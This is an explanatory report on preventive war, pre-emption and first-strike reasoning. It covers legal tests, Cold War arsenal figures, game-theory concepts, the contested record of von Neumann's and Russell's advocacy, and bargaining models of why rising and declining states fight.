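# Preventive War and First-Strike Reasoning, from von Neumann to the Race for Advanced AI

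## The meaning of preventive war, pre-emption and first strike

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects a rival to become more dangerous, although no attack from that rival is imminent. The idea is much older than nuclear weapons, but it became urgent after 1945, when the United States alone had atomic bombs and could expect the Soviet Union to build them eventually. Some Americans, by most accounts including the mathematician John von Neumann, thought their country should attack before the Soviet arsenal grew. Once both sides had bombs, strategists worried more about the argument that a state might have to strike first because its rival was about to. Some writers on artificial intelligence now apply both arguments to states that compete to build systems more capable than people.

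People use the terms "preventive war", "pre-emption" and "first strike" loosely, and governments sometimes have a reason to. Most of the confusion clears up when we ask why the attacker strikes now instead of waiting, and what the attacker intends to destroy.

### Why strike now

Pre-emption is striking first in the belief that a rival's attack is imminent. A state that pre-empts wants to strike first rather than second, whereas one that wages preventive war wants to fight sooner rather than later, according to *Striking First* (2006), a study by the American research organisation RAND for the US Air Force.

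The standard example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt and then Syria in June 1967, which Israel launched because it expected a coordinated assault from its neighbours. The standard example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iraq had no bomb at the time, but Israel feared that the reactor would let it build one some years later. RAND calls the 1967 war arguably the only unambiguous case of pre-emption in a century, and finds preventive wars far more common, though still infrequent.

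Pre-emption and preventive war require different knowledge. A leader considering pre-emption has to judge forces that already exist. The enemy's intention is harder to judge, since an enemy who mobilises may be bluffing or afraid. A leader considering preventive war has to forecast the rival's strength years ahead. He also has to guess at the rival's intentions, but more vaguely, usually from a theory about how such regimes or powerful neighbours tend to behave. German leaders in 1914 believed that industrial growth would soon make Russia too strong to beat. RAND notes that they overestimated how fast Russia was growing, and that this preventive motive was mixed with a pre-emptive one, because once the July crisis began, Germany, Russia and France each wanted to move before the others.

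The US Defense Department's dictionary, as RAND quotes it, reserved "preemptive attack" for cases of "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent", and defined preventive war by a belief that conflict is inevitable. Both definitions seem too strict about the attacker's certainty to be useful for analysis. A state that attacks because it thinks an assault tomorrow is likely has the same motive as one that is certain, and a state may start a preventive war merely because it finds the chance of a later attack unacceptably high. RAND prefers a continuum of "anticipatory attack", with pure pre-emption at one end and pure prevention at the other.

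Some cases are harder to classify. The danger from the Osirak reactor was distant, but Israel had limited time to act. Its government said that bombing the reactor once it was running would have spread radioactivity over Baghdad. Such urgency does not make an attack pre-emptive, because pre-emption requires the attacker to believe that an enemy attack is imminent.

Some surprise attacks are neither preventive nor pre-emptive. RAND excludes Pearl Harbor from both categories, arguing that Japan's underlying purpose was offensive because it struck the American fleet in 1941 to stop it from interfering with a conquest of Southeast Asia. Other scholars class the attack as preventive because Japanese leaders thought war with the United States was inevitable and saw an oil embargo draining their strength. The dispute is over Japanese motives, so the definitions alone can't settle it.

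### What the attacker means to destroy

Nuclear strategists use "first strike" to mean an opening attack meant to destroy the bomber bases, missile silos, submarines in port and command posts that the rival would need to retaliate. The phrase is misleading because in ordinary English it means any attack by the side that hits first, and even RAND sometimes uses it for anticipatory attacks in general. In this report it always has the narrow sense.

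A first strike has to overcome the other side's second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb such an attack and still retaliate with devastating force. This capability depends on the weapons that survive, so a peacetime count of warheads is a poor guide to it. If an attacker can destroy 95 per cent of the other side's weapons, a state with 5 bombs will probably have none left. A state with 200 will have 10, and one with 1,600 will have 80, which is enough to ruin any country on earth. Like building more weapons, hiding them, moving them around or putting them under the sea increases the number that survive.

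First use is a broader idea than first strike. It means being the first to use a nuclear weapon in a war, at any scale and against any target. For much of the Cold War, NATO reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first if Soviet armies were overrunning Western Europe. Firing a few small warheads at tank columns would have been first use but not a first strike, because it would have left the Soviet missile force intact.

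A state's reason for attacking now does not determine what it tries to destroy. Germany's war in 1914 was in part preventive, yet no German general thought he could disarm Russia with an opening blow, and the plan was to defeat armies in the field. An American attack in 1950 on every Soviet bomb and bomber base would have been both preventive and a first strike. Israel's opening blow in 1967 was pre-emptive and, within the limits of conventional weapons, disarming, because it wrecked the Arab air forces. A small country that expects an invasion at dawn and seizes the bridges the invader needs pre-empts without disarming anyone. The attack on Osirak was aimed at another kind of target, the means of building a weapon that did not yet exist.

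### How the law treats anticipatory force

International law is mostly concerned with the first question. Its traditional test, which lawyers still call the Caroline test, comes from an incident in December 1837. British forces crossed the Niagara River into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. In the correspondence that followed, the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation", and that it had used no more force than the necessity required. Pre-emption can pass this test, but preventive war almost by definition can't, because a state that acts against a danger some years away has time to deliberate.

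Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, but Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read strictly, this means a state must wait for the attack to begin. A looser reading is that "inherent" preserves the older customary right, including the Caroline test. RAND sides with the looser reading and holds that truly pre-emptive attacks are acceptable as self-defence, while preventive attacks usually are not. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general reached much the same view in 2004 and said that a state with a good case for preventive action should take it to the Security Council, which can authorise force.

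Governments tend to call their attacks pre-emptive because that label is more respectable than "preventive". The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on terrorists and hostile states even where no attack from them was imminent. Washington and London then described the 2003 invasion of Iraq in the same terms. As RAND points out, that war would have been pre-emptive only if Iraq had seemed poised to launch an attack that could not have been pre-empted later. Israeli officials called their attack on Iran in June 2025 a pre-emptive strike, and the American and Israeli governments made a similar case for the war they began against Iran in February 2026. A government's label is therefore weak evidence of whether its attack was preventive or pre-emptive. What the attackers expected to happen, and when, is better evidence.

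### The two arsenals

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and dropped two on Japan in August. Its monopoly lasted until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. The table gives the size of both arsenals in selected years. The American figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993), except the 1962 warhead count, which comes from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet figures come from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table posted by CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

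| Year | US warheads | US megatons | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | none |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | none |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | none |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.8 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |
| 1957 | 5,543 | 17,546 | 660 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 |
| 1962 | 25,540 | 12,825 | 3,322 |

The last column is less reliable than the others. Kristensen and Norris (2013) note in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that Moscow has released very little about its stockpile, so outsiders have had to estimate it. CNDP's American figures are well above the official ones (235 warheads for 1949, against 170), which is a reason to treat its Soviet figures as rough too. The exact numbers don't change the general picture of a very large American lead that lasted through the 1950s.

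The American nuclear arsenal was small during the monopoly. Its thirteen bombs in 1947 could have wrecked about a dozen cities, but they could hardly have stopped the Soviet army from marching into Western Europe. By the time the United States had several hundred bombs, the Soviet Union had a few as well. The public argued about these issues with little knowledge of the numbers, because the US government kept its totals for 1949 to 1961 secret until 1993.

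Hydrogen bombs account for the jump in the third column. An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen, or thermonuclear, bomb uses such an explosion to fuse light atoms, and it can be far more powerful. The United States tested its first thermonuclear device on 1 November 1952. From 1954 to 1955 the number of American warheads grew by about two fifths, while their total explosive power grew more than eightfold. Vaynman and Williams (2005), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, say that both countries had hydrogen bombs by 1953, roughly a thousand times as powerful as atomic bombs. That overstates the Soviet device of August 1953, which drew only part of its force from fusion and was perhaps 25 or 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union first tested a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

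Intercontinental ballistic missiles cut the flight time between the United States and the Soviet Union from hours by bomber to about thirty minutes. The Soviet Union flew the first such missile over its full range in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik on the same type of rocket that October. Despite the alarm this caused, deployment was slow. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002* lists just 6 American warheads on intercontinental missiles in 1959. In November 1960 the first American submarine armed with nuclear ballistic missiles went on patrol. An enemy could not easily find it, which made it close to an ideal second-strike weapon.

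### Payoff, equilibrium and zero-sum games

Much of the argument about striking first uses terms from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what someone else decides. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern established the field in a 1944 book. A reader new to the field needs to know three of its terms.

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that the player cares about. For a shopkeeper who cares only about money, the payoff of a sale is the profit. When the outcome is uncertain, game theorists multiply each possible payoff by its probability and add up the results. For someone who values every dollar alike, a 10 per cent chance of losing $500 is as bad as losing $50 for certain. Nearly all the disagreement is about which payoffs and probabilities to use. Anyone who does this calculation for a war must first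 decide how much a burned city counts and how likely the enemy is to attack.

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player would do better by changing only their own. Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. If both charge a high price, each earns $300 a day. If only one cuts its price, it earns $400 and the other earns $100. If both cut, each earns $200. Each station earns more by cutting, whatever the other does ($400 rather than $300, or $200 rather than $100), so the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price. Both would earn more if both charged the high price, so an equilibrium isn't necessarily the best outcome for the players. There can also be more than one equilibrium. Everyone driving on the left and everyone driving on the right are both equilibria, and which one a country ends up in depends on what each driver expects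 the others to do.

In a zero-sum game, one player wins exactly what the other loses. In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. If the faces match, the first player takes a dollar from the second, and if they differ, the second takes a dollar from the first. A player who always shows heads will soon lose to an observant opponent, and in equilibrium both players choose at random with equal odds. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of moves has such an equilibrium if the players may randomise.

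The players of a zero-sum game have nothing to bargain about, because no outcome is better for both. Wars are seldom zero-sum, and nuclear wars are not, because both sides can lose nearly everything and both gain by avoiding the fight. An analyst who models two hostile states as players in a zero-sum game rules out by assumption every deal that they might have preferred to war.

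## What von Neumann and his contemporaries proposed

Von Neumann, who helped to found game theory, is the person writers most often quote in favour of bombing the Soviet Union. There is little evidence that game theory led him to this view, although popular accounts tend to explain it that way. Much of what people repeat about his views on preventive war comes from one paragraph in a magazine. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote far more on the subject. He wanted the West to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum, and scholars still disagree about whether this made him an advocate of preventive war.

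### The source of "why not today?"

The famous remark is "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Von Neumann supposedly added that if the proposal was for five o'clock, he would ask why not one o'clock.

The philosopher David Blitz traced the quotation's sources in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* (2002). William Poundstone took it for *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1992) from the historian Steve Heims, whose joint biography of von Neumann and the mathematician Norbert Wiener appeared in 1980. Heims took it from Blair's *Passing of a Great Mind* (1957), an obituary that the American weekly *Life* printed on 25 February 1957, seventeen days after von Neumann died. The three publications therefore provide only one independent source for the quotation.

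Blair, a journalist, wrote that von Neumann "was remarking" this in 1950, which suggests he said it more than once. Blair did not say who heard it, where von Neumann said it, or how seriously he meant it. The same article also quotes von Neumann as saying, "With the Russians it is not a question of whether but when", and reports a similar remark that the hydrogen bomb was not a question of whether but of when to start calculating. Either von Neumann favored this phrasing or someone edited his words.

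There are other reasons to treat Blair's obituary with caution. It gives von Neumann's age as 54 when he was 53, and calls him the principal discoverer of implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing it. The physicist Seth Neddermeyer had proposed implosion at Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, before von Neumann improved it. The obituary also consists largely of anecdotes. Halmos (1973), a mathematician and former assistant of von Neumann's, warned that many of the stories about him were "undocumented and unverifiable", though he thought that even the invented ones gave a strong hint of what von Neumann was like.

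On the other hand, Blair quoted von Neumann's wife and several colleagues, and many people who had known von Neumann were still alive to correct Blair's account. Blair also stated, separately from any joke, that von Neumann was one of the few scientists to advocate preventive war. This is fairly good evidence that people around von Neumann understood him to favour an attack, but it is poor evidence for his exact words and no evidence that he had worked out a plan.

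Blair's paragraph also contains an argument, which writers quote much less often than the joke. According to Blair, after the defeat of Germany and Japan, von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons immediately and use them before the Soviet Union could develop its own. He thought that the world had become too small for nations to manage their affairs independently, that world government was inevitable, and that nobody could establish it while Soviet communism dominated half the globe.

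This is a political argument whose main premise is that the two systems would eventually have to fight. Someone who accepts that premise hardly needs game theory to conclude that it would be better to fight while the enemy has no bomb. Blair described game theory elsewhere in the article and mentioned its use in military strategy, but he did not connect it with preventive war. He also gave no targets, number of bombs, estimate of the dead or terms for ending the war. The payoffs in modern retellings of von Neumann's reasoning are later reconstructions.

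Blair's summary of the argument refers to the years of the American monopoly, but he dates the joke to 1950, after the first Soviet test. The United States then had about 300 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps five. An attack could no longer have kept the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, and would have had to destroy the few it had. If Blair's date is right, von Neumann still supported an attack after the Soviet test, and the test may have made him more impatient.

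### Von Neumann's offices and his own words

Von Neumann was much more involved in nuclear policy than most people who talked about preventive war. In 1945 he sat on the committee that chose targets for the atomic bomb in Japan, and worked on the expected blast, the likely deaths and the best height for the explosion. He favoured Kyoto as the first target, but the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, ruled it out. From 1950 he advised the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, which assessed new weapons for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and over the next two years he became a consultant to the Central Intelligence Agency, the Air Force and the new weapons laboratory at Livermore.

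In October 1954 the White House announced von Neumann's appointment to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian body that ran the American nuclear programme. He had been a consultant to Los Alamos since 1943 and was a member of the commission's advisory committee (*Atomic Energy Commission*, Physics Today, 1954). He was also the leading scientific advocate of the intercontinental missile. Blair credits study groups led by von Neumann with rescuing that project in 1954, when it had bogged down over guidance, heat resistance and the miniaturisation of components. In July 1955 von Neumann helped persuade President Eisenhower in person, and a directive that September gave the missile the highest priority of any research programme.

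None of these posts let him decide on war, but they gave him regular access to the people who did. They also gave him several occasions to put his views on record, and the views he recorded are more restrained than the joke. His biographers quote a letter of November 1951 to Lewis Strauss, a financier who had served on the Atomic Energy Commission and later chaired it. Von Neumann told Strauss that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably end in total war, and that the United States should therefore arm as fast as it could. Someone could have written this whether they wanted to attack that year or only to be ready.

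The Senate section of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy considered his nomination on 8 March 1955. People usually quote his testimony for his description of himself as "violently anti-communist, and much more militaristic than the norm". The transcript is in the Joint Committee's *Confirmation of AEC commissioners, June 1953 to Mar. 1955* (1955), so readers can check the wording and context, which they cannot do for the 1950 remark. But a person can be militaristic without supporting preventive war. The New York Times (1955), in *Dr. von Neumann Backed for A.E.C.*, reported that the senators approved him unanimously and that his support of Oppenheimer came up. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos, had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb and had lost his security clearance in 1954. Von Neumann had testified for him despite disagreeing with him about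 the bomb.

Von Neumann also published two pieces on the subject that year. In "Defense in Atomic War" he argued that missiles with nuclear warheads could decide a war within weeks, so the side under attack would no longer have time to invent countermeasures. "Can We Survive Technology?", published in the business magazine *Fortune*, argued that the earth had become too small for the forces people could now release on it. He thought it impossible to ban the dangerous techniques and keep the useful ones, because they were largely the same. He had no general remedy and thought people would have to make a long series of sensible decisions, with "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

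Neither piece calls for an attack on the Soviet Union. By 1955 the Soviet arsenal had grown to perhaps 200 warheads, so von Neumann may have changed his mind, or he may have thought that the moment had passed. In any case, a serving commissioner could hardly have recommended a surprise attack in *Fortune*. His missile work does not show whether he still favoured a first strike, because a missile that can reach Moscow in half an hour is useful for both retaliation and a first strike. Biographers supply an answer according to their opinion of him. Heims contrasts him unfavourably with Wiener, who refused to do military work after 1945, while Norman Macrae's 1992 biography is admiring, but this difference in tone does not help establish what he thought in 1955.

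### Russell's ultimatum

Russell went to prison for opposing the First World War, but he was never a strict pacifist. He thought that nearly all wars were evil and that a few of them were necessary, and he supported the war against Hitler. After 1945 he believed that only a world government could prevent a nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to such a government. By Blair's account, von Neumann believed much the same.

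On 1 September 1945, Bertrand Russell wrote to a friend, Gamel Brenan, that the only thing that could save the world was for America to make war on Russia within two years and establish a world empire by means of the atomic bomb. He called this "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". Seven weeks later, he published a more limited proposal in the magazine *Cavalcade*. The United States and its allies should form a confederation and invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet Union still refused after having time to reconsider, he wrote, the conditions for a justifiable war would be met, and "a casus belli would not be difficult to find". *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) lists the article's conditions: the other state must have refused to join and be beyond peaceful persuasion, the war must be winnable without complete exhaustion, the world government must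 be democratic, and the purpose must be a system in which wars are less likely.

In 1946 the United States offered the United Nations the Baruch Plan, named after the financier who presented it. Under the plan, an international authority would control atomic energy, with inspectors to enforce its rules, and the United States would give up its bombs. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. Russell then tied his threat to Soviet acceptance of international control, and for a time he sounded confident that the threat would work.

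| Date | Where | What Russell proposed | Did he expect Moscow to yield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | *Cavalcade* | Join a confederation, or face war after time to reflect | Not stated there, but he was fairly hopeful in other articles |
| 1947 | Speech, printed in *New Commonwealth* | Insist on atomic control "to the point of going to war" | "Highly probable" |
| December 1947 | Royal Empire Society | An alliance that tells Russia to join or fight | Inclined to think so |
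| March 1948 | *The New Leader* | The same threat | "No opinion" |
| April 1948 | *Horizon* | Arm Western Europe, with no ultimatum | No; he expected war |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | Defends the ultimatum and thinks war worthwhile | No |
| June 1948 | *Dagens Nyheter* | Invite Russia to join and strengthen Western defences | Refusal "all too likely" |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | Strengthen the Western alliance | "Singularly little hope" of agreement |

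The Russell Archives' catalogue entry *BRACERS Record Detail for 85852* quotes the harshest lines of Russell's letter of 5 May 1948 to Marseille, a psychiatrist in California. Russell thought that Western Europe would be lost to civilisation for centuries in a war with the Soviet Union, but that the war would still be worth fighting. He wrote that communism "must be wiped out", and he did not expect a threat alone to make the Russians give in.

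Other people who feared the Soviet Union thought the threat unwise. Albert Einstein, who also wanted a world government, proposed inviting the Russians to join, forming it without them if they refused, and trying to bring them in later. Russell thought this would merely postpone the problem. George Kennan, the American diplomat who devised containment, warned in 1947 that "tactless and threatening gestures" could put the Kremlin in a position where it could not back down even if it saw that backing down was sensible. If Kennan was right, the ultimatum itself made the Soviets less likely to comply. Blitz defends Russell but counts it as a weakness that Russell never answered Kennan and did not seem to know his work.

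Russell also assumed that the West would win quickly while it alone had the bomb. He could not have known how few bombs the United States had in 1947. His letter to Marseille shows that by 1948 he expected Europe to suffer terribly in the war he was prepared to accept.

### Was it preventive war?

Perkins answers yes, with a qualification. He distinguishes the view that the West ought to attack from the view that it ought to attack *unless* the Soviet Union accepts international control. He then divides the second view into a hopeful version, whose holder thinks Moscow will probably give in and recommends a threat he believes will keep the peace, and a pessimistic version, whose holder thinks Moscow will probably refuse and so recommends what he believes will be a war. Perkins considers the pessimistic version much harder to defend. On his reading, Russell held the hopeful version in public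 from 1945 to 1947, stated the pessimistic version only in the letter to Marseille, and never called for an unconditional attack.

Blitz does not think that even Russell's conditional proposal counts as advocating preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he could face the death penalty if he does not confess. The officer wants a confession, unlike a prosecutor who asks the court for a death sentence. Blitz's example of real advocacy is von Neumann, whose remark also begins with "if" but gives the Soviet Union no way to avoid the bombs.

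Several scholars think this difference is too fine. Douglas Lackey called the *Cavalcade* article a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war, because it demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. He thought no state would accept that demand, so it was barely a condition. Perkins replies that Moscow would have lost only its right to arm and make war, and could have kept its form of government. That is a fair correction, although the distinction would probably have mattered little to Stalin. Ronald Clark, one of Russell's biographers, conceded that Russell had never formally urged preventive war but thought he came "perilously close". Poundstone saw only a difference of degree between Russell and von Neumann.

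Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a preventive war. Blitz uses the Defense Department's definition, under which the attacker must believe that war is inevitable, and argues that Russell did not believe in historical inevitability. But if Moscow had refused and the West had carried out the threat in 1947, no Soviet attack would have been imminent, and the West would have been hurrying because Russia did not yet have the bomb. That would have been a preventive war by any ordinary definition. Russell himself told an interviewer in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", so he did not intend an empty threat. It seems most accurate to say that he advocated threatening a preventive war and, for about two years, expected the threat to be enough.

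How much Russell's expectation matters depends on what he thought would happen without an ultimatum. Suppose an early war would do 20 units of harm, a later one with both sides armed would do 100, and an agreement would do none. If the chance of a later war is 50 per cent, the expected harm from waiting is 50. The expected harm from the ultimatum is at most 20, even if Moscow is certain to refuse, so the ultimatum is better than waiting. If the chance of a later war is only 10 per cent, the expected harm from waiting is 10, and the ultimatum is better only if the chance that Moscow gives in is above 50 per cent. Perkins's distinction therefore matters a great deal to someone who thinks the two sides can probably live together. By 1948 Russell mostly thought they could not. Stalin could still avoid war by accepting the condition, but Russell's case for the threat no longer depended on his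 doing so.

In *Horizon* in April 1948, Russell ranked the outcomes he thought worth considering. He put an agreement to divide the world into zones first, then "a war soon, ending in an American victory", then a Russian victory, and last a drawn war. He thought the division unlikely and wrote that he expected a war. He did not call for an ultimatum there, so the article is consistent with Perkins's claim that the letter to Marseille is the only place where Russell combined the threat with an expectation of refusal. But the letter looks less like an aberration given that he had published most of its pessimism the month before. Blitz attributes the letter's tone partly to the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, although the full blockade began only in late June, seven weeks after Russell wrote it. In early May the Soviet authorities were only restricting traffic.

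Russell's talk at Westminster School on 20 November 1948 did the most damage to his reputation, but it is one of the weaker pieces of evidence against him. He recommended making the Western alliance strong enough to convince the Russians that they could not win a war. When a listener asked what chance Britain would have of surviving another war, Russell said that if "the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in", there were three possibilities: war before Russia had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission and said that the choice between the other two seemed clear.

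When Russell corrected the typescript for publication, he italicized the words about Russian policy. The *Daily Worker*, a Communist newspaper, had already reported that he was calling for atomic war. Nigel Lawson, a pupil at the school who later became chancellor of the exchequer, recalled half a century later that Russell had advocated a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union before it got the bomb. Nicholas Griffin, the editor of Russell's letters, pointed out that Lawson had left out Russell's condition, and Lawson replied that Russell had expected it to be met. Lawson was probably right, judging by what Russell wrote elsewhere that year, but Russell was answering a question about surviving a war, and his answer fell short of proposing to start one.

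### Russell's later accounts

Russell described his position differently over the next twenty years, which made it harder to understand. A week after the Westminster talk he wrote to *The Observer* that he had not urged immediate war and had said only that the democracies should be ready to use force and should make this clear to Russia. In his Nobel lecture of December 1950 he proposed that cities keep bathing pools with mechanical sharks for people who craved excitement, and that anyone who advocated preventive war should spend two hours a day with them. The following spring he admitted in the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he told *The Nation* that the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention".

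Russell's early denials are mostly accurate if "preventive war" means an immediate attack without conditions. In 1954, however, the *Saturday Review* printed his letter to Marseille, with his permission, and after that he began to admit to more. When the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated a preventive war against the Soviet Union, he replied, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He explained that he had not advocated nuclear war, but had wanted to put great pressure on Russia and thought it would probably have given way.

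A reader of *The Listener* pointed out that this contradicted his 1953 denial. Russell answered that he had completely forgotten ever favouring such threats. This is hard to believe, because his 1953 letter had referred readers to the *New Statesman* letter in which he admitted it. During the 1960s he said he had made the suggestion only in private, although Perkins counts more than a dozen public statements on Russia and war between 1945 and 1948. In his autobiography he mentioned only the 1948 letter and the 1948 school talk, and defended them by saying he had thought Russia very likely to yield, although he had written the opposite in the letter.

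Clark thought Russell was trying to hide a warlike period that had become embarrassing once he was leading campaigns against nuclear weapons. Ray Monk, a later biographer, also saw a cover-up and thought it began with Russell's wish to keep his standing with the Labour Party. Blitz blames exasperation and the ambiguity of the phrase "advocate war": Russell had explained himself so often that he eventually accepted his critics' description in order to get on to his reasons. Perkins suggests that Russell had forgotten the letter, was shocked by it, and found it easier to confess to the milder policy he had held earlier. Perkins's explanation is still a guess about motive, but it fits Russell's mistakes best, because nearly all of them make the letter look less harsh than it was. Any attempt at concealment was a poor one, since the *Saturday Review* had printed Russell's explanation beside the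 letter.

### John Williams and Leo Szilard

Lists of scientists who favoured preventive war often also include John Williams and Leo Szilard. The legal scholar Jules Lobel, citing the historian Marc Trachtenberg, named them alongside Russell and von Neumann. Williams was a mathematician and a leading figure at RAND, where von Neumann was a consultant. Lobel did not quote Williams, so his list is evidence only that Williams had this reputation. We cannot learn from it whether Williams wanted an ultimatum or a surprise attack, or when.

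The case of Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who first conceived of a nuclear chain reaction, is more doubtful. Gene Dannen, who has studied Szilard for decades, checked Trachtenberg's references and says Trachtenberg misunderstood them. They appear to consist of other people's recollections and a letter Szilard wrote in 1944 to Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research. In the letter, Szilard argued that no peace could last if two powers had atomic bombs, unless a political union bound them. He concluded that it would be necessary "rigidly to control all deposits, if necessary by force".

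The deposits were the ores from which a bomb could be made. Szilard was willing to use force to control them, which brings his position closer to Russell's. But he was writing more than a year before the first bomb test, when the Soviet Union was an ally, and he did not say that the force should be nuclear or that the United States should attack Russia. In December 1947, the same month that Russell told the Royal Empire Society that Russia should join an alliance or face war, Szilard published an open letter to Stalin. He wrote that the world could escape another war only if both countries rose above the situation, and that one of them would have to take the lead.

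## The argument for striking before a rival grows stronger

Von Neumann thought war between the United States and the Soviet Union was inevitable, and by 1948 Russell mostly agreed. If war is certain, a government can choose only when to fight, and while the enemy is arming, the earliest date looks best. Political scientists have since developed another argument for preventive war that does not assume war is inevitable. A state may attack because it expects its rival to become strong enough to dictate the terms of peace.

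### If war is bound to come

Suppose a war now would do L1 units of harm to the state considering an attack, and a later war would do L2, which is larger because the rival will be better armed. If the probability of the later war is q, the expected harm from waiting is q × L2. Striking now therefore does the state less expected harm only if q is greater than L1/L2.

With losses of 10 and 100, the threshold is 0.1. Someone who considers the later war inevitable puts q at 1, but the argument also favours striking if q is only 0.2. But most long rivalries would exceed such a low threshold. A risk of a quarter of one per cent a year adds up to nearly 12 per cent over fifty years, so anyone who accepted these figures would have to attack almost every hostile neighbour that was arming.

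The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a defeated country rebuilds and the later war happens anyway. Let r be the probability of this. The expected loss from striking now is then L1 + r × L2, which is less than the expected loss from waiting only if q − r is greater than L1/L2. If r is 0.4, the threshold for q rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If r is 0.9 or more, striking does not reduce the expected loss even if waiting is certain to lead to the later war.

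In the late 1940s, r would probably have been high unless the United States was ready to occupy the Soviet Union. American bombs might have destroyed reactors and laboratories, but Soviet physicists already knew that an atomic bomb was possible, and an attack would have given them a stronger reason to build one.

A rival's new weapons can make an early attack look urgent, but they may also make a later war less likely by making it more terrible. Suppose they raise L2 from 100 to 1,000, and fear of them cuts q from 0.5 to 0.005. The expected loss from waiting then falls from 50 to 5. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought the war that von Neumann expected. They may have been lucky, so this doesn't prove that q was low in 1950, but it is some evidence against estimates near 1.

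A government that decides not to attack this year can usually still attack next year. Suppose a year's delay would raise the harm from an early war from 10 units to 12, the rival can't attack in the meantime, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the year will show an attack to be unnecessary. The expected harm from waiting a year and then deciding is 0.7 × 12, or 8.4, compared with 10 from striking at once. Striking at once makes sense only if the harm from delay is rising quickly. It is not obvious that it was for most of the American nuclear monopoly. The American arsenal was growing quickly while the Soviet Union still had no bomb, so the Americans were gaining striking power by waiting.

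### Why the two sides don't make a deal

War destroys things both sides value, so a state that fears decline ought to be able to find a bargain that it and its rival both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) illustrates this with two people dividing $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of taking the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. The more fighting costs, the wider the range of such splits.

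This reasoning assumes that the two sides can divide the prize, that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that they roughly agree about who would win. If each is sure of winning, each will demand at least $80 and no split will satisfy both. Fearon thinks dividing the prize is seldom the obstacle, because states can pay each other or trade concessions on other issues. As an extreme example, he mentions that Mafia families have avoided fighting over building contracts by using lotteries to allocate them.

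The usual account of preventive war looks incomplete. A rising state does not want a war while it is weak, so it has good reason to buy off its stronger rival. The declining state has less reason to fear a later attack than people suppose, because war will still be wasteful when the rival is strong. Fearon concludes that an expected shift in power is not enough to explain a war between rational states. Something must also stop them from making a deal, and in his view the obstacle is that the rising state cannot bind itself to keep one.

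A simple model shows how this happens. Suppose two states dispute something that yields 1 unit of benefit each year. They value each year's benefit at d times the previous year's, so with d = 0.9 the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 1/(1−d) = 10. The declining state would win a war now with probability p and a war later with probability p'. Fighting either war would reduce its total benefit by c. The winner keeps the stake permanently. If there is no war now, the rising state makes all the later offers, and the declining state can only accept them or fight.

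War now is worth p/(1−d) − c to the declining state. If it waits, it gets at most the whole stake this year, which is 1. From next year the rising state will offer just enough to prevent a war, which is worth p'/(1−d) − c, or nothing if that number is negative. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + d × max(0, p'/(1−d) − c).

Now let p be 0.9 and p' be 0.5, and suppose war costs each side 3. War now is worth 9 − 3 = 6 to the declining state and 1 − 3 = −2 to the rising state, so both would be better off with a binding agreement to split the stake 7–3 permanently. Without a binding agreement, the rising state would offer only 2 next year, because the declining state could then get only 5 − 3 = 2 by fighting. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 to the declining state, which is less than the 6 it expects from war now, so it attacks.

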